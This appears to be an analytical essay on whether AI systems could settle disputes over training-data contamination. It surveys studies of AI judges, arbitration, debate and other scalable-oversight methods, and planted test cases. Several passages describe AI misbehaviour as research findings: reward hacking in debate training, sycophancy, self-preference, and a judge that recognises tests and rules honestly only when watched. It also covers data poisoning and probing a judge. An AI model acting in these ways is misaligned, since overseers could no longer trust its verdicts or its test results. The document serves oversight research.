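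Mathematicians could therefore write a rule about credit, explain their reasons for it, and ask the oracle only for the facts the rule depends on. If they asked "Did the drafts make a significant contribution?", the oracle would also have to decide what counts as significant. They could keep that decision for themselves by asking "By how much did the drafts raise the chance of finding this proof within 88 hours?"

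## How well do AI judges perform today?

No one has published a test of an AI judge on a question like that, and scoring one would be difficult because the right answer in a real dispute such as Buckmaster's is unknown. There is evidence from easier tasks. Legal scholars have given language models cases that human judges had already decided, an arbitration body uses an AI system on building disputes, and AI developers routinely use language models to grade the output of other models.

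### Deciding court cases

In the best-known comparison of AI and human judges, *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges, this time using GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models. The task was to decide a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The experiment varied whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. GPT-4o responded to the precedent and ignored the portrayal, as a decision-maker who cared only about the law would. A group of students who had taken the same test did much the same, but the federal judges had been swayed by the portrayal and not by the precedent. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge, and none of them worked.

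Their next paper, *Silicon Formalism*, tested GPT-5, released by OpenAI in August 2025, on a more everyday problem that 61 federal judges had already faced. A car accident happens in one state, both parties live in another, and a court in a third has to choose which state's law applies. Wyoming has a firm rule that the law of the place where the accident happened applies. South Dakota has a looser standard that favours the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case. The experiment varied which of these two approaches applied, where the accident happened and which party seemed more sympathetic, making eight versions. According to *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, a French account of the paper, GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did so about half the time. Computertrends' *AI jako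 soudce* lists the scores of the other models that Posner and Saran tested.

| Decision-maker | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 only four months before GPT-5, so the improvement was very fast. This suggests that the ability to apply a stated rule to stated facts won't limit AI judges for long. But two models already have perfect scores on this test, so it can't measure how much better a superintelligence would be. The test is also narrow, because its questions are eight closely related versions of one car accident. Even a model that answered a hundred unrelated questions correctly could still have an error rate of about 3%.

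Half of GPT-5's perfect score also depends on an assumption. Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann, who designed the original experiment, assumed that South Dakota's standard requires the law of the state where both parties live. That reading is reasonable, but standards are meant to leave some room for judgement, so in the cases under that standard, GPT-5's 100% measures its agreement with two professors' judgement. An AI deciding whether a draft made a "significant" contribution in a contamination dispute would have to make the same kind of judgement, but without an answer supplied by experts to check it against.

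The test itself might be contaminated. Klerman and Spamann made their study public before OpenAI released GPT-5, so the problem and its official answer could have been in its training data. Both were probably available for GPT-4.1's training too, yet it scored 50%, which is some evidence that GPT-5 worked the answers out. The same result on a new problem would be more convincing.

### Is strict rule-following a merit?

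Lawyers call a judge who decides strictly by the rules a formalist. Legal realists, who began writing in the early twentieth century, argued that judges also respond to fairness, experience and the likely effects of a ruling. Posner takes the realists' point seriously. In an April 2026 lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he noted that law students apply rules as rigidly as the AI does and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He and Saran argue that human judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because they can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad result.

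The war crimes experiment supports this argument better than the car accident experiment does. In the war crimes case, sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges, which could be called either mercy or bias. In the car accident case, sympathy had no significant effect, yet the judges still departed from the law about half the time, which is hard to call mercy. Posner himself says the judges sometimes made plain factual or legal errors. Some may also have preferred the law of the place where the accident happened, whatever the doctrine required. Such judges would appear to follow the law in Wyoming but not in South Dakota, and the experiment's design can't separate this preference from a difference between rules and standards.

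Both sides should want formalism on questions of access. Buckmaster is a sympathetic figure, one professor against a very large company, but his story of being asked why he would ruin his career has no bearing on whether a training file contains his draft. Formalism is less clearly the right approach to deciding the consequences. If Buckmaster had left OpenAI's default setting on, a formalist might treat that as permission and look no further, while a realist would ask whether a mathematician could have been expected to understand that he was helping a competitor.

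Prompting may not be enough to get the second kind of judge, since the prompts that Posner and Saran tried didn't turn GPT-4o into one. They suspect that the training text is part of the reason. Judges don't always give their real reasons in their opinions, and textbooks describe an idealised system in which judges only follow the law. A model trained on these texts learns what Posner calls the "official story". Mathematics has an official story too. Mathematicians cite the results they use but seldom mention the conversation that suggested the approach, so a judge trained on published papers would learn little about how mathematicians really pass ideas to one another.

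### Sentencing and court backlogs

Other researchers have tried to measure accuracy where no correct answer exists. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), forthcoming in *Justice Quarterly*, compares the sentences that models and judges would impose, using the judges' average sentence as its benchmark. Every model came closer to that average than the judges did, and the paper infers that models which pass this test are "closer to any plausible ground truth".

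A model can be closer to the judges' average than the judges are and still be less accurate. Suppose two judges give four and six years for the same crime. Their average is five, and each is one year away from it. A model that gives four and a half years is only half a year away. But if the right sentence is eight years, the judges are wrong by three years on average and the model by three and a half. Closeness to the average shows that a model is consistent. Consistency matters a good deal to a defendant who might otherwise draw a harsh judge, but it doesn't protect against a mistake that all the judges share. For the same reason, a panel of mathematicians would be a poor benchmark if they all underestimated how easily ten thousand agents could find the forced approach.

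The largest experiment in real courts tested an AI assistant for judges rather than an AI judge. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* describes a randomised trial with 1,559 trial judges, about half of all those in Pakistan. One group received JudgeGPT, a research tool built on GPT-4 that searches Pakistani rulings and laws and answers with citations. These judges also attended six lectures on how to use the tool and check its output. A second group received the tool with only a general seminar on technology, and a control group received the seminar alone. The tool had little effect without the training. Districts with a moderate number of trained judges resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, a rise of 6.3%, and the rate of appeals fell slightly.

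This is better evidence than any simulated case can provide, because the results affected real litigants. It supports using AI as an adviser to people who have learned when to distrust it. The trained judges' rulings also won 59% of comparisons of quality, against 42% for the control group's. A language model made these comparisons, though two Pakistani lawyers validated the method. Research on AI graders has shown problems with using one AI to grade work that another AI helped to write.

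### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

Arbitration is closer to what a contamination dispute would need, because the parties choose a private decision-maker and agree to accept the result. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that has run such proceedings since 1926, announced an AI arbitrator in September 2025. It opened the system to users on November 3, according to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The system handles two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone, and both parties have to opt in.

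Despite its name, the AAA's AI arbitrator is, in the terms used here, an adviser to an arbiter. The parties upload their claims, evidence and legal authorities, and each party can correct the AI's summaries of them. A human arbitrator reviews the summaries with the parties' comments and settles how the AI should structure its legal analysis. The AI then analyses the issues and drafts an award, which the human revises as needed and issues. The human arbitrator can reject the AI's analysis, as Georgetown Law's *AI Arbitration* notes, and takes responsibility for the award. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) reports that the AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 past construction awards.

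It is harder to tell how much the human decides. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the parties never see the AI's analysis of the key issues or its draft award. A losing party therefore can't tell whether the arbitrator rewrote the draft or signed it after a quick read. In Mealey's International Arbitration Report's *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, lawyer Omer Er warns that the human could become a "passive endorser". He also points out that 1,500 past awards contain their writers' biases and can't contain arguments that nobody had yet made. Contamination disputes consist largely of new arguments. A Canadian decision has already set aside an award for overreliance on AI, according to Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*.

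The published results concern time and money. The AAA claims that cases finish 20–25% sooner and cost 35–45% less than comparable arbitrations, figures that National Law Review attributes to early testing. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* reports the AAA's projection that a typical small case will take 30 to 45 days, down from 60 to 75. That is a saving of 40–50%, about twice what the AAA reports from its trials, so at least one of the figures is either aspirational or based on a different set of cases. The AAA's account of the system doesn't include how often arbitrators change the draft, or how often they would have reached the same decision without it. Having some arbitrators write down their decision before they open the draft would be an inexpensive way to measure the second.

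A good record here would also be weak evidence that the tool could settle contamination disputes. Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) reports that the AAA considers the tool "not suitable", at least for now, for disputes with live witnesses or complex factual issues. The Navier–Stokes dispute has both, since Buckmaster and Bubeck give different accounts of a telephone call and the relevant facts would have to be found among 130 billion tokens.

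The AAA has since added a Resolution Simulator, announced in March 2026. One party submits its documents and receives a non-binding prediction of how an arbitrator might rule, based on the same reasoning as the AI arbitrator, according to American Arbitration Association (2026). Dechert recommends that lawyers try out a case on it before filing and organise their submissions so that an AI can read them easily. The simulator may encourage people with weak cases to settle, but it also lets a party revise its case until the prediction is favourable, which would be a serious problem if no human made the final decision.

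### Oracles in prediction markets

In prediction markets, the word "oracle" already refers to whatever decides what happened. People bet on an event, and someone then has to declare the outcome so that the winners can collect. Polymarket, one of the largest of these markets, has relied heavily on a system called UMA, which is designed on the assumption that most outcomes are obvious and only the rest need much effort.

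In the version that Polymarket used in mid-2025, anyone could propose an answer by putting up a bond, usually a few hundred dollars. The answer stood if nobody challenged it within about two hours. A challenger also had to put up a bond, and whoever was wrong lost money. The first challenge normally led to a new proposal, and a second sent the question to a vote among holders of UMA's digital token. They voted in secret and revealed their votes afterwards, and those who had staked more tokens had more voting weight. Voters on the winning side earned a reward, and those on the losing side lost a small part of their stake.

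The best-known failure involved a Polymarket bet on whether Volodymyr Zelensky, the Ukrainian president, would wear a suit before July 2025. On June 24 he came to a NATO summit in The Hague in a black jacket and matching trousers. Many news outlets called the outfit a suit, and the market's rules referred to a consensus of credible reporting. After more than one challenge, the token holders decided that he had not worn a suit. People had traded more than $200 million on the question, and many of the losers accused large token holders of voting to protect their own bets.

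Whether or not that accusation is true, the system gave voters poor reasons to be accurate. It paid them for agreeing with the majority, so a voter who believed the answer was yes but expected the others to say no would do better to vote no. The penalties were also small. A voter who staked $1 million and lost a tenth of one percent of it for a wrong vote would lose $1,000, which wouldn't discourage someone with $100,000 riding on the result. A contamination panel made up of AI companies would have the same problem. But even honest voters might have disagreed, because the rules never defined a suit, and even a superintelligent judge couldn't have found the missing definition.

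The political scientist Andrew Hall has proposed replacing the voters with a language model. Each bet would name a model version and an exact prompt before anyone put money down, and nobody could change either later. Hall advises the investment firm a16z, which has a stake in Polymarket's competitor Kalshi, so this is partly an industry proposal, and it has no track record. The main idea is still good, because a model has no bets of its own and people can check in advance how it reads a rule and stay away if they dislike the reading. Companies and mathematicians could likewise agree on a judge and a set of questions before the next disputed proof appears, while neither side knows which answers would help it.

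Fixing the prompt in advance would prevent manipulation of the question, but it wouldn't make the chosen wording a good one. In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), the law professor Jonathan Choi put five legal questions to language models in 2,000 phrasings each and found that the answers varied with the phrasing. If a model says yes to 60% of the phrasings and no to the rest, fixing one of them in a contract makes the answer depend on an arbitrary choice of wording. Asking the question in many ways and reporting how often the answer changes would be more informative.

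People can also tamper with what the model reads. Harvard Law School's *can chatgpt replace judges* reports on a Harvard panel about AI judges, where one speaker described work by Google researchers on how cheaply someone could plant a false fact in a model's training data, for example by buying expired web domains for as little as $60 or editing Wikipedia in Slovak. A model whose weights are fixed before the bet is safe from later tampering with its training data, but it has to read the news to find out what happened, and someone with a large bet could plant stories there. In a contamination dispute, the accused company supplies most of what the judge reads. If the company also had a copy of the judge, it could privately submit its own records a thousand times, learn which ones led to an adverse verdict, and then look for a reason to leave those out. This would be easier the more people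 knew about the judge in advance.

### Order, flattery and self-preference

AI developers use AI judges on a far larger scale every day. Paying people to compare millions of answers is slow and expensive, so developers ask a language model which of two answers is better. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues made the practice respectable with *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023), which found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. But when they swapped the order of the two answers, GPT-4 kept to the same verdict in only 65% of cases, and an early version of Claude did so in about 24%.

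Nobody would use those models as judges now, and order effects are fairly easy to deal with. The investigator can run every comparison in both orders and treat a verdict that changes as a tie. A long dispute is harder, because nobody can practically present ten thousand documents in every order. As Wills notes in work on legal decisions by AI, the order of evidence influences even professional human judges, and the parties can at least wipe an AI's memory and start again.

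Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, is more troublesome in a dispute because the parties can cause it on purpose. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five AI assistants in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to have written it or to like it, and they often abandoned correct answers when asked if they were sure. The researchers traced part of the problem to training on human preferences, since people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. OpenAI later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

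Removing the parties' names and opinions from the file, and forbidding them to argue with the judge after a verdict, can shield the judge from some of this. But a party who has found a real mistake looks much like one who is applying pressure, so the ban could also block valid corrections. An AI that never changed its verdict when Mestre said "you missed an account" would be as bad as one that always did.

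Models also tend to favour their own work. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had models rate summaries of news articles and identify which ones they had written. Models such as GPT-4 identified their own summaries more often than chance. When the researchers trained models to be better or worse at this, the models' preference for their own summaries rose or fell accordingly.

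An AI judge that prefers its own answers isn't biased if those answers are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated justified preference from bias by using problems in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming whose answers could be checked. Stronger models preferred their own answers more often, and much of the time those answers were correct. But when they got a problem wrong, stronger models were also more likely than weaker ones to prefer their own answer. Reasoning at length before giving a verdict reduced this bias.

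This evidence suggests that more capable judges make fewer mistakes but find the remaining ones harder to notice. It is some of the most relevant evidence about a superintelligent judge, though it would be rash to extend the trend very far beyond the models tested. If a superintelligence wrongly concluded that OpenAI's agents would have found the forced approach unaided, asking it to review its ruling might well produce a longer explanation for the same conclusion.

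### Preference leakage

A judge may be related to the model it is judging even when that model's name is hidden. Developers often train new models on text that an older or larger model has written, because such text is cheap and good. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the model that wrote the training text later serves as the judge. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 answer the same large set of prompts, trained small "student" models on each model's answers, and then had the three large models judge the students. In most pairings, a judge gave its own student a higher win rate than another judge gave the same student.

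The effect grew as more of the student's training text came from the judge. It was stronger on subjective questions than on mathematics, and it also appeared, usually in a weaker form, when the judge and the student's teacher were different models from the same family. The judges were poor at recognising their own students' answers, so they couldn't be relied on to disclose the conflict of interest. They were probably responding to habits of style and content that they had passed on but didn't recognise as their own.

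Li and colleagues rightly call this a contamination problem, because the judge's preferences have entered the training data of the model it assesses, much as exam answers might. The model scores well partly because it resembles the judge. This can happen without anyone cheating, and searching the model's training data for the test questions would not reveal it.

The models in the study are now old and the student models were small, so the size of the effect may be different today. The conflict would be worse in the disputes of September 2026 than in the laboratory. An OpenAI judge assessing OpenAI's proof might share much of its training text with the agents that wrote it. It could therefore find their choice of method natural and conclude that they didn't need anyone else's drafts. This is an extrapolation, because the tests measured which answer a judge prefers, but deciding where an idea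 came from is at least as subjective.

A judge from another company would help less than it seems, because the researchers also used AI. Buckmaster and Alpöge used both Claude and Codex, and Mestre used Claude. Almost any judge that OpenAI or Anthropic could offer would be related to models used on both sides of the dispute. Models from different companies may also share biases because they learn from much of the same text.

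This also weakens the judge's evidence. A draft and a company's result might be similar because the draft influenced the result, or because the same model helped to write both. In the earlier example, a similarity three times as likely with influence as without it raised the probability of influence from 20% to 43%. If a shared assistant makes that similarity twice as common in cases without influence, the probability rises only to 27%. Buckmaster's drafts might have reached OpenAI through his heavy use of Codex, but that use might also explain why the company's proof looks like his, even if the drafts had no influence.

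## How could people check a judge more capable than they are?

Biases like these would matter less if people could check each verdict themselves. Sometimes they can, even when the judge is far more capable than they are, because an answer that was hard to find may be easy to check.

### Verdicts that carry their own proof

The Navier–Stokes proof is the clearest example. Lean has checked it, so nobody needs to trust the agents that wrote it. People still have to trust the checking program and read the formal statement of the theorem to make sure it matches the Clay Institute's problem and not an easier one, but the statement is far shorter than the proof.

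People can check some findings in a contamination dispute with little need to trust the judge. If the judge reports that a particular training file contains Buckmaster's draft, an engineer can open the file and look, so the finding doesn't depend on the judge's honesty.

The opposite finding is much harder to prove. A complete search can show that the draft's exact words appear nowhere in the files, if the company has handed over all of them. It can't show that the draft's ideas are absent, and a lack of influence is harder still to prove. The judge could prove in Lean that certain starting figures lead to a 7% probability of influence, but it would have to assume those figures, which are what the parties would dispute. This kind of checking therefore helps an honest company least, because the company needs a finding of no influence, which nobody can prove.

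### How debate works

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let weaker judges supervise or check more capable systems. The best known is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two copies of an AI each commit to an answer to the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A person who knows much less than either copy decides which one gave more true and useful information. Only one copy can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The method depends on the paper's central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

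Irving and colleagues meant debate mainly as a way to train an AI. After debating itself many times, the AI should learn that honest answers win, and it could then answer questions without a debate. In a dispute, people would probably want a debate as well, so that the losing side could see the reasons for the verdict. The superintelligence would argue both sides, and people would judge.

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory they require. A judge with limited time can answer some questions alone. If somebody supplies the evidence, the judge can also answer questions whose evidence is hard to find but quick to check, such as whether a training file contains a certain draft. Irving and colleagues showed that a many-round debate between two perfect debaters lets the same judge answer any question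 in a much larger class called PSPACE. A computer could answer these questions with a reasonable amount of memory, but it might need longer than the age of the universe.

Irving and colleagues give the example of counting prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below a million, but suppose one debater, Alice, claims there are 78,499. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and if her total is wrong, at least one of those figures must be wrong too. Her opponent, Bob, points to a wrong one. Alice then has to divide that half in two, and so on. After about twenty rounds they are arguing over a single number, and the judge can expose the false total by checking whether that number is prime, without counting the others. For numbers of up to 300 digits, about a thousand rounds would be enough, while checking the numbers one by one would be impractical. Irving and colleagues call this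 only an analogy and don't expect real systems to achieve all of it.

### An imagined contamination debate

Suppose two copies of a superintelligent AI have read OpenAI's records and Buckmaster's drafts, and a mathematician who has read neither must decide whether the drafts influenced the proof. One copy argues that they did. Its best evidence is an unusual exponent that appears in both the proof and a draft of August 12. The other copy defends OpenAI and cites a September 4 message in which an agent calculates the exponent. The first copy replies that another agent had used the same exponent a day earlier without explaining it. The defender must now find an even earlier calculation or concede the point.

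By this stage the mathematician has read one lemma, one paragraph of a draft and two messages, out of 130 billion tokens. She didn't have to know where to look, because each debater searched for whatever would most weaken the other side's case. A human investigator working alone might never have found either message.

The mathematician also has to know that the messages are real. In a small experiment by Irving and colleagues, debaters argued over which digit a picture showed by revealing one pixel at a time, and they couldn't lie about a pixel. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the accuracy of a weak image classifier from 59.4% to 88.9%. But the researchers point out that nobody can usefully debate how a hidden coin landed. If OpenAI had deleted the messages of September 3, the accuser could show that records were missing but not what they said.

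Even if the exponent did come from the draft, the agents might have found the proof without it. The mathematician can't settle that by reading one message, because it depends on what thousands of agents would otherwise have done. The defender would need a much longer argument, and debate has trouble with long arguments.

### Obfuscated arguments

In the prime-counting example, Bob can point to the wrong half only if he can count the primes in each half himself. The theorem allows this because it puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. Real debaters have limited computing power. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how developers might use debate to argue that an AI is safe, but concedes that nobody knows whether debate works under such limits.

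In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a problem they found when they had people debate physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument whose conclusion both sides knew was false, though neither knew which step was wrong. The honest debater could say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater could say the same about a long, correct argument, so the judge couldn't tell the two situations apart. Barnes and Christiano could construct flawed arguments of this kind for all the physics questions they had been studying.

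Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests prove that it is not prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater could pick some value X and argue that the number has no prime factor below X and none above it, so it has none at all. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but would have to factor the number to say which. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate, because the judge could learn that factoring is hard and become suspicious. Judges of the physics arguments had no similar reason for suspicion.

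In the imagined case, the defender might break its argument into ten thousand claims, one for each agent. Each claim is that the agent would have done equally useful work without the drafts. Suppose the conclusion needs every claim to be true and exactly one is false. If the mathematician has time to check a hundred at random, she has a 1% chance of finding the false one. If a thousand were false, she would almost certainly find at least one. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust a long argument only if random checks would expose its flaws, either because the argument is not too long or because only many flaws would make it fail.

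One way round the problem is to ban this kind of division. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates that an honest side can win with a realistic amount of computing, even against an opponent with vastly more. The debaters must write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this may be impossible in practice. An AI may reach a conclusion through a short internal calculation that would be far too long to write out in terms people understand.

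### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) later proposed rules under which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, only assigns each a probability. The prover must then choose one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low. The prover divides that smaller claim in turn, and the process repeats until a person can judge what is left. If neither side can find a mistake, the estimator wins.

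Suppose the estimator assigns a probability of 99.9% to each of the ten thousand claims about agents. If the claims are independent, the chance that they are all true is below 0.01%. To defend its argument, the prover must show that some of these probabilities are wrong, which it can't do if it doesn't know where its own flaw is. The paper proves that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computing power than the prover.

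Some true conclusions also lose. An honest prover is guaranteed to win only if it has a stable argument, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion. An argument that needs ten thousand claims to all be true isn't stable, but an argument that the agents had found the forced approach by fifty separate routes, any one of which would have been enough, probably is. The proof also assumes that people judge the smallest claims correctly and that both AIs play close to their best. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused a mistake in its main theorem. Three of the authors found the mistake, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

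The rules reject unstable arguments, which the paper describes as erring on the side of safety. This is sensible if an AI is arguing for a risky plan, because people can refuse the plan. A contamination dispute has no safe side. If no stable argument exists, an innocent company may lose when the prover has to show that the drafts had no influence, and Buckmaster may lose when the prover has to show that they did. Choosing which side acts as prover therefore decides who bears the burden of proof, and people would have to settle that question of fairness before the debate.

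The theory also doesn't show that AIs would learn to play the game well. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models as prover and estimator on questions about long texts. The training had hardly any effect, and the estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%. In a sample debate, the prover's smaller claims drifted away from the original question, and the estimator gave most of them probabilities near 50%. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn, and deny that the models' size caused it. Their evidence doesn't support that denial, because their largest model had eight billion parameters and they themselves list size and computing power among the likely causes. They rightly say that their results don't refute the theory.

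### Debates before human judges

Debate has worked best when the debaters can read something that the judge can't, and outsiders in a contamination dispute are in that judge's position. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about work at New York University and Anthropic, describes an experiment in which student debaters argued over questions about long stories. The human judges saw only the short passages that the debaters quoted. After several months of practice, the judges' accuracy reached about 84%, roughly ten points higher than with a single adviser who might have been assigned the wrong answer. They were still confidently wrong about 6% or 7% of the questions.

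Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without a debate, and language-model judges reached 76%, compared with 48%. The models are now well out of date, so the results show only that the method could work on questions of this kind.

More recent results with people are less impressive. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked members of the public to choose between a true and a false statement about a little-known technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. The starting figure was low partly because the researchers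 had arranged for about half of the participants to begin with a mistaken view of the subject. Even after the debate, accuracy was not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers also claim that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was far from statistically significant.

These participants had much less information than the earlier judges, since each debater made only three statements of at most 100 words. They also didn't have months of practice. A mathematician ruling on a Millennium problem would have more time and expertise. Several people might also do better than one. In the same study, weighted voting among human judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

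A persuasive debater could exploit the way people judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In most debates, one side used one of four manipulative styles, adding length, jargon or fallacies, or framing the case early in a way designed to stick. This moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was accusing the right person. None of the four styles had a statistically significant effect alone.

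The title overstates the evidence. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI models, so they didn't measure the effect of average rhetoric. They also left the other side's statements unchanged, so no opponent pointed out a fallacy or complained about the jargon. A real opponent would have, and debate relies on such objections. On the other hand, a superintelligence could find much more effective styles than those in the study, and some might work on a judge who had been warned about them. If both debaters used such styles equally well, neither would gain an advantage on average, but the judge would find it harder to see who was right.

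### Debates before AI judges

People can't judge thousands of debates themselves, so they could have a weaker AI that they already trust do it, but the evidence for this is mixed. In the study by Carro and colleagues, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. In most settings, debate did not help the AI judges as it had helped people.

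*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a plausible explanation. In the study, a strong model solved programming problems and visual puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was correct. Debate added a critic, which could agree or disagree with the solution. In three of the five pairings of models, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. The critic had no effect in the other two pairings, where it was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge did much less checking of its own after seeing the criticism, which it should have verified rather than taken on trust.

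Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as the researchers acknowledge, but the same advice would make sense for people. A mathematician who hears that the drafts and the proof share an exponent should look at both documents before she gives the point any weight. The study also found that a single criticism achieved nearly as much as a longer debate. If that held for contamination disputes, an AI judge could publish its verdict with its evidence, another AI could criticize it once, and people could check the fault that the critic identified. This would take much less work than a full debate. However, the critic in this study was free to agree, so the results may not apply when an AI has to defend a side that it knows to be wrong.

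Debate may not be the best format for very weak judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared it with a procedure in which two AI advisers work through their disagreement together. Cooperation beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judges, but did slightly worse with stronger ones. A human judge would be very weak compared with a superintelligence, so cooperation might work better, but only if at least one adviser is trying to be accurate. If both advisers were copies of a model biased in its maker's favour, they would quickly agree on the wrong answer.

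Google DeepMind has tested debate for its original purpose, training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a model learned to solve mathematics problems by trying to convince a weaker AI judge that its answers were right. Its accuracy rose at first and then fell, because it had learned to win the judge's approval for wrong answers. Adding a critic, played by the same model, largely prevented the fall and raised the best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. A model trained on the true answers reached 77.3%.

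This is encouraging for anyone who wants to train an oracle without also training it to mislead its graders, but the researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won nearly every time, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues think this kind of exploitation probably happens by default. They could detect it because every problem had a known answer, but if a contamination judge had learned to persuade in this way, nobody would see its accuracy fall.

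### Testing the judge on planted cases

Examiners can create contamination cases with known answers by contaminating models themselves. They could collect unpublished drafts from consenting mathematicians and toss a coin for each draft to decide whether to train a model on it. The model would then work on the same problem as the draft. The judge would receive the records and say whether the model had trained on the draft, and the examiners would check its answer against the coin toss.

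Influence takes more work to check, because the examiners would need to run several models with the draft and several without it. If the success rates were 80% and 60%, they could see whether the judge, given the records of a single run, estimated a difference of about 20 points.

The number of cases limits what such a test can show. Suppose the judge really errs in 1% of cases. The chance that it would still get 300 independent cases right is

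0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049,

or slightly less than 5%. So if it makes no errors in 300 cases, the examiners can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is at most about 1%. As a rule of thumb, *n* cases without an error give an upper limit of about 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases. A single error in 300 would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

The limit applies to both kinds of error combined. If half of the 300 cases were contaminated and half clean, the examiners could say only that the judge wrongly clears at most about 2% of contaminated cases and wrongly condemns at most about 2% of clean ones. The cases also have to be independent. Planting 300 drafts in one model would be much cheaper than training 300 models, but if that model happened to be easy for the judge to read, the judge would get all 300 right for the same reason.

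This also works only if real disputes resemble the tests. Nobody can afford to train hundreds of frontier models from scratch, so the examiners would use small models or give a large one brief extra training on the drafts. Material that a model learns late in training seems to leave clearer traces, which would make the tests easier than real disputes. Real companies may also have lost or hidden files. The examiners could imitate this by having a separate team remove evidence before the judge saw it, though the team might not think of everything a company would.

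Planted cases can also reveal a judge's bias toward its maker, which a good record in disputes between other parties can't. Examiners could give OpenAI's judge cases in which they knew OpenAI was at fault. A judge that always cleared its maker would fail the first one. However, AI models sometimes recognise when they are being tested. A judge that could do this might rule honestly in every planted case and still protect its maker in a real one, so a perfect record would show only how it behaves in tests.

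Suppose there is a 5% chance that the judge is biased in this way, and a 20% chance that a biased judge could recognise all the tests. If it passes them, the chance of bias falls to

(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95) ≈ 0.01,

or about 1%. If a biased judge had a 90% chance of recognising the tests, passing them would lower the figure only to 4.5%. A superintelligence would presumably be very good at noticing that a case was artificial, so the same test would provide less reassurance about it than about a weaker judge. The examiners could make recognition harder by mixing planted cases with real ones and building them from genuine company records. They would also have to keep the judge's maker from finding out which were which.

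### Visible reasoning and interpretability

Investigators could also search the judge's chain of thought for signs of bias, even though it might be incomplete. If the judge wrote that a finding of contamination would embarrass its maker and then looked for reasons to avoid that finding, that would be strong evidence of bias.

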